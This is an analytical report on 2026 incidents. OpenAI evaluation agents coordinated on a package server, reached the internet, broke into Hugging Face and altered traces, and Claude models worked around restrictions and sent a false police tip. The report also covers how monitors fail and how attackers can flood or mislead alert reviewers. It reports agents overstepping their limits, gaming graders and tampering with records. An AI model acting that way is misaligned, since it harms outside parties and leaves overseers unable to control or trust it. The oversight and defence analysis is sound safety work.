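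Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said which team it was, how the team explained what it saw, or whether it told anyone in security. The message board stayed up. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI began training the persistent model on 11 June, and that model could read the messages earlier models had left.

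The server could have linked this sign to the later ones. If the team had attached a note to the server's record saying that agents were exchanging messages there and reaching the internet, the next people to investigate the server would have found it.

### 27 June: an accurate diagnosis

On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package server. The next day a security tool raised an alert because something in the research network was checking many machines for open connections, a common early step in a break-in. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that its agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation.

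The staff did the triage well but then made a bad decision. OpenAI gives no reason for the decision, but the staff may have assumed the activity was benign because people expect a test of hacking ability to set off alerts about hacking. But ExploitGym allowed agents to attack the programs in their tasks, not OpenAI's network, so the activity was not legitimate just because it came from the evaluation.

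Two facts could have changed the decision. The May team had observed that agents had been reaching the internet, which put people outside OpenAI at risk. Two accounts that no staff member had created had also appeared on the package server's list of administrators the previous evening.

### 4 to 7 July: a repaired server

The agents' activity overloaded the server late on 4 July. The outage led to an alert on 5 July, and this time the responders found the unauthorised administrator access. They took the server offline, saved a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, and evaluations resumed on 7 July.

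The responders repaired the compromised server quickly and competently, but they did not deal with the reason agents kept attacking it. OpenAI acknowledges that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at that point, although its own on-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier. The 27 June investigation had the information the responders were missing, and the saved copy of the server's storage may well have contained the messages too.

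The rebuilt server fixed the flaws OpenAI knew about, but the tasks were the same, and so was the model, which had trained while the first message board was in use. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the start of the first relevant agent runs at about 21:00 on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again about three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July, and had a new message board by that afternoon.

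A team watching for new messages or outside connections on the rebuilt server could have learned within a day that the repair had missed the cause. OpenAI does not describe an alert about either.

### 8 to 18 July: the break-in

OpenAI's account contains no alert about these agents between the restart and 19 July. The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face then cut off their access.

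Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruders had reached its data. OpenAI did not suspect that its own agents might be the intruders.

Hugging Face's investigation turned up the name of OpenAI's package server, which linked the intrusion to OpenAI. If Hugging Face had found the name by 17 July, the two companies could have made the connection that day by comparing the intruder's addresses with OpenAI's. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could have prevented much of what happened at OpenAI two days later.

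### 19 and 20 July: matching credentials

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual use of accounts that belonged to the package server. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, as they had in June, and this time they stopped the evaluation, beginning the shutdown at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the shutdown, agents took over part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

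Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model and used material that earlier agents had left on the package server. A risk score for the server would have combined all of this activity, whereas scores for each run or model version would have separated the later agents' activity from that of the earlier ones.

Nobody yet suspected a connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. It had also found OpenAI's server name and the same outside storage account. Two companies investigating unrelated intrusions would almost never find the same credentials, so one match was stronger evidence than weeks of odd behaviour on the package server.

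### Who knew what

Three groups at OpenAI had investigated or observed the problem before the break-in.

| Group | Agents exchanging messages | Agents reaching the internet | Agents controlling the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, late May | Saw it | Saw it | Had not happened yet |
| On-call responders, 27 June | Saw it | No sign that they knew | Began the day before; no sign that they knew |
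| Responders, 5 and 6 July | Not apparent to their leaders | Probably knew, since they restricted the requests agents could make | Saw it |

Someone with all three facts would have known that the agents could plan together, reach outsiders and take over a server, which is roughly what they did to Hugging Face a few days later.

All three groups were looking at the same server, so searching for its name in a shared log of past investigations would have been enough to find this out, without a sophisticated correlation algorithm. However, the team that made the May observation may not have considered it a security matter, and so might never have logged it. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

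### The tasks nobody could solve

The signs also had a common cause, and it was a mundane one. Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22%. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Any one unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any one solved task:

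(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

When an agent that has learned not to give up cannot succeed in the intended way, it starts to look for other ways. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work on a task. The notes in May had also begun with tasks that depended on files the agents could not reach.

METR found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the test scored their answers so they could trick it into passing them. Stealing solutions seems to have been a lesser goal, and many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solutions.

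OpenAI calculated the 93% figure after the incident, but the idea behind it was available earlier. ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be impossible and, according to METR, estimated their share at 30% to 40%. A team could have grouped the tasks that no model had solved in advance and compared their anomalies with those of other tasks. A 47-fold difference would have been visible even in a small sample.

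The gap between 22% and 30% to 40% is also odd. If the creators' estimate is right, models had produced correct answers to some tasks that have no intended solution, which would itself have been a warning sign. But the estimate could be too high.

The incident blurs the distinction between a harmless fault and an attack. It began with a set of broken test questions, which were about as innocent as a faulty software release, but it led to a real attack.

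### The outside inquiry

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, nearly ten a minute. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

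The investigators had about 1,300 traces, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each trace and about 65 working years for all of them.

They therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used roughly $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per trace. A company might pay that much after a serious incident, but it could hardly pay it for every run in a large fleet.

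METR says these AI analysts were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of traces. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one described an agent's attempt to change Hugging Face's code but did not make clear that the change was malicious.

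GPT-5.6 Sol was investigating an incident in which about 5% of the agents were copies of itself. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, more than three people could check properly in six days, so the overload had only moved from the traces to the reports.

The way OpenAI selected traces greatly affected how many of the agents involved the investigators could study. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 traces, which it had found by searching for known signs of the intrusion. That search could find only agents whose part in the attack OpenAI already knew how to recognise. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 traces from agents that had used the main message board, and these captured nearly all of the agents involved. To check this, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for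 the agents that had written them. They concluded that their traces covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

METR found that agents had altered some of the traces OpenAI gave it. The alterations it saw were small and obvious, but it could not exclude better-hidden ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. The two may be referring to different logs. Either way, a company that relies on traces should keep a second record that its agents cannot reach.

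The inquiry did not examine why staff missed the early signs. OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were out of scope. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the findings, adds that the inquiry did not cover checking the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but the published account of who saw what still comes from OpenAI.

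### Would the current monitor have caught it?

OpenAI now uses a monitoring system that reads agents' reasoning as well as their actions. No such monitor ran on these evaluations, but OpenAI claims that its current system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

The claim is plausible, partly because it doesn't require fast detection. The agents reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and first took data from Hugging Face about 76 hours later. The monitor would have had about 52 hours to detect the activity and still page staff more than a day before the breach.

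The agents were also easy to read. METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope and joined anyway, and they wrote this down in their reasoning. There were plenty of them as well. On the main message board, 76 agents had posted within six hours of the first message. If a monitor caught only one in twenty such agents, and its misses were independent, it would still have a 98% chance of catching at least one of the 76:

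1 − 0.95⁷⁶ ≈ 0.98

Copies of one model are not independent, so the true chance would be lower, but a mediocre monitor could still have raised the alarm in time. The claim is therefore weak evidence of how good the monitor is. It could be true of a monitor that misses most individual bad runs, which would probably miss an incident involving one agent.

OpenAI also made the claim already knowing what had happened. It says that it used hindsight to make its retrospective reviews better at finding this type of behaviour. It does not expressly say that it tuned the deployed monitor in the same way, but people who knew about the incident built the expanded system, and it may not detect the next incident. OpenAI gives no details of a test, such as which traces the monitor was given or how many false pages it would have raised in the same week.

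Anthropic ran a similar check on its own incidents and published a less flattering result. In four cases between January and July 2026, Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the three cases it had studied in depth. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run has ended missed the most worrying case. In that case, the model kept insisting that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted its reasoning.

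As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's agents did not try to disguise their reasoning. A monitor that would have worked on them could still fail on a model that sincerely or conveniently believes its actions are harmless.

A page is also only useful if someone acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a conventional security tool raised an alert. The people who responded understood much of what was happening but let the evaluation continue. The claimed improvement therefore depends at least as much on the rule introduced with the new monitor as on the monitor itself. Under that rule, staff should pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false. The June alert was accurate, so under this rule the evaluation should have stopped.

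### Fatigue, missing coverage or poor escalation

There is little evidence that alert fatigue explains this incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and other reports describe a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on, but OpenAI has not published how many alerts its responders were handling, how many of those were false, or how long any of them waited. Tired reviewers tend to close alerts without looking, whereas OpenAI says its responders traced an alert to its source on 27 June, and on 5 July found a serious compromise and took the server offline the same day.

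The three alerts came on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July (during a holiday weekend in the United States) and Sunday 19 July (at about five in the morning in San Francisco), which could point to thin staffing. If alerts were equally likely on any day, all three would fall on a weekend about once in 43 times. But patterns like this are easy to find by looking through dates after the event, and OpenAI may have on-call staff in other time zones. The dates are a reason to ask about weekend staffing, but only weak evidence that it was thin.

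Missing coverage explains the lack of alerts between 8 and 18 July well. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but nothing was monitoring what they wrote. OpenAI learned of their activity only through alerts about network disruption, an overloaded server or unusual account use. None of these alerts came while the agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

People had seen the message board in May and again in June, so the earlier failures were in escalation, not coverage. In May, the observation apparently did not reach the people who later needed it. In June, on-call staff made a decision that someone more senior probably should have made, and they seem to have had no rule that unauthorised communication between agents was enough to stop a test. In July, leaders approved a restart without understanding what the agents had been doing.

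Escalation looks like a more important failure than detection. Better monitors alone would have given OpenAI more alerts to explain away. Even with the monitors it had, OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation on 27 June or kept it paused on 7 July, and the break-in would then probably not have happened in the same form. The underlying habits would have remained, though, since agents had been leaving each other messages in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym.

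Alert fatigue may still have played a part, though the published record cannot show whether it did. A responder who had seen dozens of ExploitGym alerts come to nothing would have found it easier to dismiss the next one. OpenAI could test this by publishing how many alerts the same evaluation had raised before 27 June and what its staff had done about them.

### Anthropic's searches

The early signs at OpenAI reached people who did not connect them. Anthropic did not notice some of its incidents until it went back through old traces.

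In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 traces from security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three serious incidents. The search, which an AI agent carried out, missed a set of traces that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while preparing material for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million traces. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

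All four incidents happened because a configuration mistake had left tests built by the same outside partner connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Once Anthropic knew this, it would have found related cases faster by checking every test from that partner than by judging millions of traces on their content. The broad search was still worth doing because it could have found incidents with a different cause.

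### The October review

On 9 October, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company described a further group of cases, which it considered much less serious. They fell into four categories:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
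- Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and judged the real-world effects minimal.

Most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence. When Claude could not finish a task in the way its instructions allowed, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, notes that the cases Anthropic described in detail arose in ordinary work such as web searches, data collection and filling in forms. Anthropic thought clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have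 prevented some of them.

This is close to what OpenAI found, although the two companies' models and tests differed. In both cases, the agent took the unwanted action after its task was blocked. A monitoring team could therefore watch a run more closely when an agent repeatedly fails at a task. This signal is easy to collect because the logs already record errors and refused requests. It would also produce many false alarms, since most agents that get stuck do nothing worse than waste time.

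### The false police tip

The case that drew the most attention began on 18 July, the day before OpenAI's last alert. Claude Haiku 4.5's job was to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it might have information and that it remembered someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

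Claude's instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, making purchases, entering personal data and making destructive submissions, but they did not ban submitting forms. A monitor that checked the run against this list could have passed it, because Claude broke none of the written rules. To detect the problem, a monitor would have had to consider what the page was for and what a false statement to the police might do.

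Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic made the case public 11 days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They were thus mostly objecting to slow detection, since faster reporting could have saved 11 days at most.

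The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. This may have saved detectives time they would have spent on an invented witness, but it also removed the most likely way for someone outside Anthropic to discover the mistake. Filters can cause this problem even when they correctly discard worthless messages, because people may not learn that something is sending them.

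Nothing published about this case indicates that a reviewer ever received an alert, so there is no evidence of alert fatigue. Better correlation would not have helped, because the false tip was one form submitted in one run, with no related events to connect it to. The Hugging Face incident, by contrast, left traces in more than a thousand runs and several alerts about one server. Only a monitor that judged the action itself could have caught the false tip promptly, ideally before the model submitted the form.

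Anthropic had already moved in that direction for more dangerous behaviour. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a classifier that blocks an action and alerts a person when a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access. The run that produced the tip was supposed to use live websites, so a classifier built to detect escapes would probably have let it pass. After the October review, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

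## Deliberate distraction of reviewers

OpenAI's agents overloaded a package server in July 2026, apparently as a side effect of their activity and not to keep responders busy. But someone could cause a similar disturbance for that purpose, and in 2012 US authorities thought bank fraudsters had probably done so.

Deliberate distraction can overwhelm reviewers' limited attention because causing an alert usually takes far less effort than checking one. If a program can trigger an alert every second and a reviewer needs 20 minutes to check each one, the program creates work 1,200 times as fast as the reviewer can do it.

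### Flooding, decoys and trained dismissal

Flooding means causing so many alerts that reviewers can't read them all. No single alert has to be convincing, because the attack succeeds if the genuine alert is still unread when the damage is done. A decoy incident is a convincing false emergency that occupies the most experienced responders. It may involve only a few alerts, so a chart of alert volume would not reveal it. In trained dismissal, an attacker causes harmless alerts of one kind for weeks, until reviewers close them on sight or write a suppression rule. The attacker then does something harmful that raises the same alert.

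| Method | What it exploits | What the team might notice | Defence to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | The number of alerts people can read | A sudden rise in alerts | Grouping, with checks inside the groups |
| Decoy incident | The small number of senior responders | A serious-looking incident with no real damage behind it | Keeping some people out of the main response |
| Trained dismissal | Habit and suppression rules | A kind of alert that reviewers always close for the same reason | Proof of permission for every dismissal |

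*An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS* (Patton, Yurcik and Doss, 2001) describes several such attacks, including hiding a real attack in noise and conditioning an administrator to ignore an activity. Their test program could falsely set off almost every alarm in the rule files of Snort, a free intrusion detector. The test didn't measure how people responded to the false alarms.

Detectors of that period often judged each packet of data alone, so a single forged packet could look like part of an attack. Patton and colleagues proposed checking whether the packet belonged to a real connection. A fleet monitor could similarly check the tool logs to confirm that a flagged command ran. This would filter out decoys that exist only as text in a trace, but not those in which an agent ran a suspicious command.

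Trained dismissal, in which an attacker gets reviewers into the habit of closing an alert, is harder to catch because it looks like an ordinary benign trigger. It works best on reviewers who close alerts because the activity feels normal, as some of the analysts did in the study by Moosmann and colleagues. If reviewers have to record who caused the activity and who authorised it each time they dismiss an alert, the attacker must fake an authorisation as well as create the habit.

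### How well the documented cases establish intent

In March 2001, the US government's National Infrastructure Protection Center warned of software that could disable an intrusion detector by flooding it with false positives. In the notice, reproduced in LinuxSecurity's *Cyber Flooding Risk Poses Danger to Intrusion Detection Systems*, the centre called this a potential vulnerability and said it was still checking the information. Krebs (2001), in *Intrusion Detection Systems*, linked the warning to Stick, a program its makers described as a stress test for detectors.

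Giovanni, the program's author, wrote in *Fun with Packets* that the attack was aimed at "the human processes that support intrusion detection". Posting to a mailing list as Cortez (2001), Giovanni reported that one commercial detector had switched itself off during testing. This shutdown was a software failure rather than a lapse in human attention. Giovanni planned to give vendors a couple of months to fix their products before releasing the program. Nobody reported an attack, and Patton and colleagues found it difficult to say whether anyone was using the technique. The 2001 warnings therefore show that people had built such tools, but not that anyone had used one to distract reviewers.

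The evidence from 2012 is stronger. *Cyber Criminals Targeting Financial Institution Employee Credentials to Conduct Wire Transfer Fraud* (2012) is a joint alert from the FBI, the financial industry group FS-ISAC and the US Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). It describes thieves who used bank employees' stolen logins to send between $400,000 and $900,000 abroad at a time. In some incidents, someone also flooded the bank's website with traffic (a denial-of-service attack) before and after the transfers. The agencies judged that the floods were "likely used as a distraction", since staff usually have to spot a fraudulent transfer at once to stop it. A program for launching such floods cost about $200.

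In December, the OCC (2012), which regulates US national banks, stated without the word "likely" that fraudsters used these attacks to distract bank staff. It added that floods had kept customers from reporting suspected fraud and had blocked the banks' warnings to customers. Thieves might have wanted that effect more than they wanted to distract staff. Given the timing, the thieves probably meant to hide the fraud, but officials inferred the aim of distracting staff. Neither alert names a bank or quotes the attackers. The OCC also noted that some groups behind that year's floods wanted publicity, so a flood alone was poor evidence of fraud.

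An overlap in time is weak evidence that one attack was meant to distract from another. In August 2026, three activist groups claimed to have knocked Japanese government and company websites offline with DDoS attacks, while Japanese hosting providers and an insurer disclosed break-ins. IntelFusions' *Japan takes a month of hacktivist DDoS and real breaches* (2026) reports that the break-ins affected hundreds of rental server accounts at hosting companies, and potentially several million. It presents the DDoS attacks as noise that drew attention from the break-ins, but gives no evidence that the same people were behind both or that anyone planned the overlap. A DDoS attack on a ministry's website would do little to occupy a hosting company's staff. The campaign also lasted all month, so any break-in disclosed in August would have coincided with it, even one that had started much earlier.

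The joint alert of 2012 advised banks to watch for spikes in website traffic and to tell wire transfer staff about them, so they would check each request more closely. A team can follow this advice without knowing whether a spike is a distraction. In a fleet, a sudden burst of alerts from one project could trigger closer checks on dangerous actions in all the others.

### Choosing what to read when the attacker knows the policy

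Game theorists model alert review as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first by committing to a policy for choosing which alerts to read. The attacker then observes the policy and picks the attack that does best against it.

It is cautious but reasonable to assume that attackers know the policy. Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization*, point out that an attacker can obtain the same software or use the same algorithms as the defender. Agents in a fleet may know even more, since some of OpenAI's coding agents can read the documentation and code for their safeguards.

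In *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, Schlenker, Xu and colleagues (2017) developed their version with experts from the US Air Force, whose networks produce millions of alerts a day. Software removes most of them, but thousands remain. If analysts read only the alerts from the most valuable systems, an attacker who learns this can attack the less valuable ones undisturbed.

A small invented game shows why randomising helps. Each hour, reviewers can read the alerts from either a payment system or a test system. An attacker knows the odds but not the choice for that hour, and succeeds only by attacking the system that reviewers don't read. If they read the payment system with probability p, and a missed attack costs D₁ there and D₂ on the test system, then

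expected damage = the larger of D₁ × (1 − p) and D₂ × p

The reviewers do best when the two amounts are equal, which happens at p = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

| Damage if missed (payment, test) | Always read the payment system | Toss a coin | Use the best odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 | 2 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 10, 8 | 8 | 5 | 4.4 |

The best odds beat a fixed ranking in both rows, but a coin toss beats it only when the systems are of similar value. Random review therefore improves on a fixed ranking only if the odds reflect what is at stake.

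This may help explain why two sets of simulations ranked the simple policies in opposite orders. Schlenker and colleagues scored policies from 0 (no damage) to −10 (the worst possible result). With four types of alert, plain random choice scored −9.65, a fixed priority order −9.09 and their optimised random policy −7.52, which still left the attacker most of the possible gain.

Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, used traffic from a test network and Suricata, a free intrusion detector. They trained a review policy by having simulated defenders and attackers learn against each other. The policy did 50% better than dividing the reviewers' time evenly among the kinds of alert, which itself did much better than following Suricata's built-in priorities.

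The published settings show that the built-in priorities failed because top-priority false alerts far outnumbered the alerts reviewers could check. There were about 91,800 false alerts per half-hour on average, and in one test the reviewers could check 1,000. The two top-priority alert types alone produced about 48,100, so reviewers who followed the priorities would never have reached anything else. Four of the seven simulated attacks raised no top-priority alerts and would have escaped review every time.

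The learned policy lost only about 5% of its performance when the defender misjudged the attacker's resources. Tong and colleagues also made a sensible exception to random selection by having reviewers always check the kinds of alert that harmless activity never caused.

Laszka and colleagues randomised the order in which reviewers take up the different kinds of alert. They also suggested shuffling the alerts within each kind, so that an attacker gains nothing by careful timing. Their data came from a hospital whose software raised 863,989 alerts over five weekdays about staff opening patients' records, for example when an employee and a patient had the same surname. Using a sample of 12 patients, they compared the policies found by a fast method with the best possible policy. They did not compare either with a fixed ranking, so the study doesn't show how much the hospital would gain from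 randomising.

*Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) combines a random order with a fixed cap for each kind of alert. The cap could help against flooding, since a flood of one kind of alert could use up only part of the reviewers' time.

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) explains that randomising what the defender watches helps only if the attacker sees the odds and not the current selection. An attacker who knows the selection can avoid whatever the defender is watching, so a fleet's operators should keep the current selection where agents can't read it.

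Most of these models also assume that harmless activity produces false alerts at a known rate, so they describe an attacker who hides among existing false alerts better than one who floods reviewers with new ones. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018) models an attacker who can add alerts to the queue, and finds that a review policy can withstand any attacker strategy only if the attacker has fewer resources than the defender. Against a better-resourced attacker, the team has to reduce the flood at its source or stop reading alerts one by one.

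### Showing reviewers fewer alerts

Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, use the term "informational denial of service" for attacks that exhaust people's attention with false alerts. They propose making some alerts inconspicuous, for example by removing the sound, so that the operator can finish checking the others.

In their model, an operator turns to each new alert as it appears, even if the previous check is unfinished. Showing only every m-th alert gives the operator more time for each one. If x is the average number of alerts that arrive during the time a proper check needs, and alerts arrive at random, then

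chance of enough time = Σ (e⁻ˣ × xⁿ / n!) for n from 0 to m − 1

The table applies this formula with x = 2, a value chosen for illustration.

| Alerts shown | Chance of enough time for each alert shown | Properly checked, per 100 that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14% | 14 |
| One in 2 | 41% | 20 |
| One in 3 | 68% | 23 |
| One in 4 | 86% | 21 |
| One in 6 | 98% | 16 |

Here, hiding two-thirds of the alerts raises the number of proper checks from 14 to 23. Hiding more than that makes each check better but leaves too many alerts unread. Huang and Zhu similarly found that their measure of risk fell and then rose as the system withheld more alerts. When an unread alert did much more harm than a correct decision did good, withholding any alerts made things worse, and the operator did better to glance at as many as possible.

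These results are numerical and were not tested on people. The model also gives the defender easier conditions than a real flood would, since 40% of the alerts in the main example come from real attacks. The system highlights alerts at fixed intervals regardless of their content, so an attacker who worked out the pattern could avoid the highlighted positions. Choosing the positions at random would prevent that. The benefit also depends on operators being interrupted, so it should be larger for someone watching a live dashboard than for an analyst who opens alerts from a queue.

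Withheld alerts can wait for the same operator or go to someone else, but Huang and Zhu accept that many would go unread when there are too few staff. The system should at least keep them for later correlation. A follow-up, *RADAMS* (2021), uses learning to adapt alert management to different settings, and lists limited attention among the weaknesses that short training can't fix.

### A flood of 540 decoys

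Suppose 600 alerts arrive in one shift and reviewers can read 60 of them. An attacker triggered 540 of the alerts as decoys, and one of the remaining 60 is genuine. If reviewers choose at random, they have a 10% chance of reading the genuine alert.

Correlation software then groups the 540 decoys because they share a source. If the team closes the group as one incident, it can use its 60 remaining readings on the other 60 alerts and will read the genuine one. But if the software has also put the genuine alert in the group, the team dismisses it along with the decoys. An attacker who understands the grouping method has an incentive to cause this mistake by making the harmful action look like the decoys.

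The table compares ways of using the 60 readings. It assumes that six reviewers can each read ten alerts and that anyone who reads the genuine alert recognises it.

| Use of the 60 readings | Chance of reading the genuine alert if it is outside the group | Chance if it is inside the group |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from all 600 | 10% | 10% |
| Close the group and read everything else | 100% | 0% |
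| Read 10 random alerts in the group and 50 outside it | 83% | 2% |
| All six reviewers work on the group | 0% | 11% |
| Four work on the group and two stay out | 33% | 7% |

Moving one reading from outside the group to a random sample inside it lowers the chance in the middle column by about 1.7 percentage points and raises the chance in the last column by less than 0.2 points. This is worthwhile only if the genuine alert is more than about 90% likely to be in the group.

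An attacker who knows the plan and can make the genuine alert fall inside or outside the group will choose whichever gives it the lower chance of being read. The best chance the team can then guarantee is 10%, by reading 54 alerts in the group and 6 outside it, which is no better than before the grouping. Grouping helps against such an attacker only if a harmful action is hard to disguise as a decoy.

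Sampling works better when reviewers select alerts by a property that is hard to fake. Suppose only 20 of the alerts in the group came from agents with access to customer payments. If reviewers read those 20 and 40 of the alerts outside the group, they will certainly catch a payment theft hidden in the group, and they have a 67% chance of catching a genuine alert outside it. They will still miss an attack in the group that doesn't need payment access. To defeat this method, the attacker would have to trigger decoy alerts from many agents with payment access.

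Reserving some reviewers addresses a different weakness, which is that a large group of alarming alerts tends to attract everyone. If all six reviewers join the response, nobody reads the other 60 alerts. Keeping two of them out raises the chance of catching a genuine alert among those 60 from zero to 33%. Closing the group and reading everything else would raise the chance further, but a team would have to be very confident to ignore 540 signs of an apparent attack.

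A team can combine the methods by keeping two reviewers in reserve on the ordinary queue while the other four investigate the group, starting with the agents that could do the most damage. This slows the main response if the flood is itself a serious attack. It would be sensible to decide in advance how large the reserve should be and who may call on it, because a convincing decoy will make every available person seem necessary. The 2012 advice to banks rests on a similar idea but doesn't include a measurement of how well a reserve works.

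### Accidental noise and AI agents

Alert floods and serious incidents often coincide by chance. In the earlier queue example, a team at 80% load took 50 hours to clear a burst of 300 alerts. If such a burst happened once a month, about 7% of unrelated incidents would begin during a backlog. If it happened once a week, about 30% would. Finding a genuine alert buried in a backlog is therefore only weak evidence that someone meant to bury it.

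Evidence that one party controlled both the noise and the harmful action is much stronger, especially if the noise served no other purpose. A written plan would be stronger still, and an agent's visible reasoning might contain one. If the noise was accidental, the team should fix its cause, but if it was a deliberate distraction, they should urgently search for whatever it was hiding.

The public accounts of the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic do not describe an agent that raised alerts to occupy reviewers. OpenAI's alerts led responders towards the agents' activity, whereas a distraction would have led them away from it. Some agents altered their traces, which is tampering with records rather than distracting reviewers. Claude had no apparent reason to distract anyone when it sent the false police tip.

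Agents have some of the abilities that deliberate distraction would require, such as coordinating through a message board. An outsider might also be able to make a fleet's agents create noise, for instance by putting misleading text on a web page that many of them read. Both possibilities are reasons to prepare for distraction, though neither shows that it has happened.

A developer could test for deliberate distraction in an isolated environment by giving agents a task that tempts them to break a rule. A random half of the agents would be told that reviewers can read only a few alerts. If the informed agents triggered more alerts than the others through actions the task didn't require, and mainly when they also broke the rule, that would suggest deliberate distraction. Their visible reasoning could support or weaken that interpretation. A negative result would be less informative, because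 an agent that suspected a test might behave differently in ordinary work.

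## Deciding when to stop the agents

Responders usually have to decide whether the agents can keep running before they can find out whether an alert comes from a fault, an attack or a distraction. OpenAI's August 2026 rule sets out what should happen if they run out of time.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a rule that covers only the most severe alerts. The responders who receive the page can end the experiment at once. The company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive.

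OpenAI's rule reverses the usual burden of proof. In most security work, a system keeps running until someone shows that an alert is genuine. The two approaches differ only when the evidence is unclear. Suppose an agent logs in to a database with a password it found in a file, and the person who assigned the task is asleep. After half an hour, the responders know that the login happened but not whether anyone allowed it. Under OpenAI's rule, they stop the agent instead of letting it work until morning, as they would under the usual approach.

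A sensible rule is to let responders dismiss an alert about real behaviour as a false positive only if they can point to a permission that covers that particular action. If only alerts about behaviour that did not occur counted as false positives, responders would have to pause an agent even after finding that a manager had approved its action, which OpenAI presumably doesn't intend. But if any innocent-sounding explanation were enough, responders could clear an alert like the one on 27 June by saying "it's only the hacking test".

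OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay of up to 35 seconds, which comes from a cache of earlier permissions.

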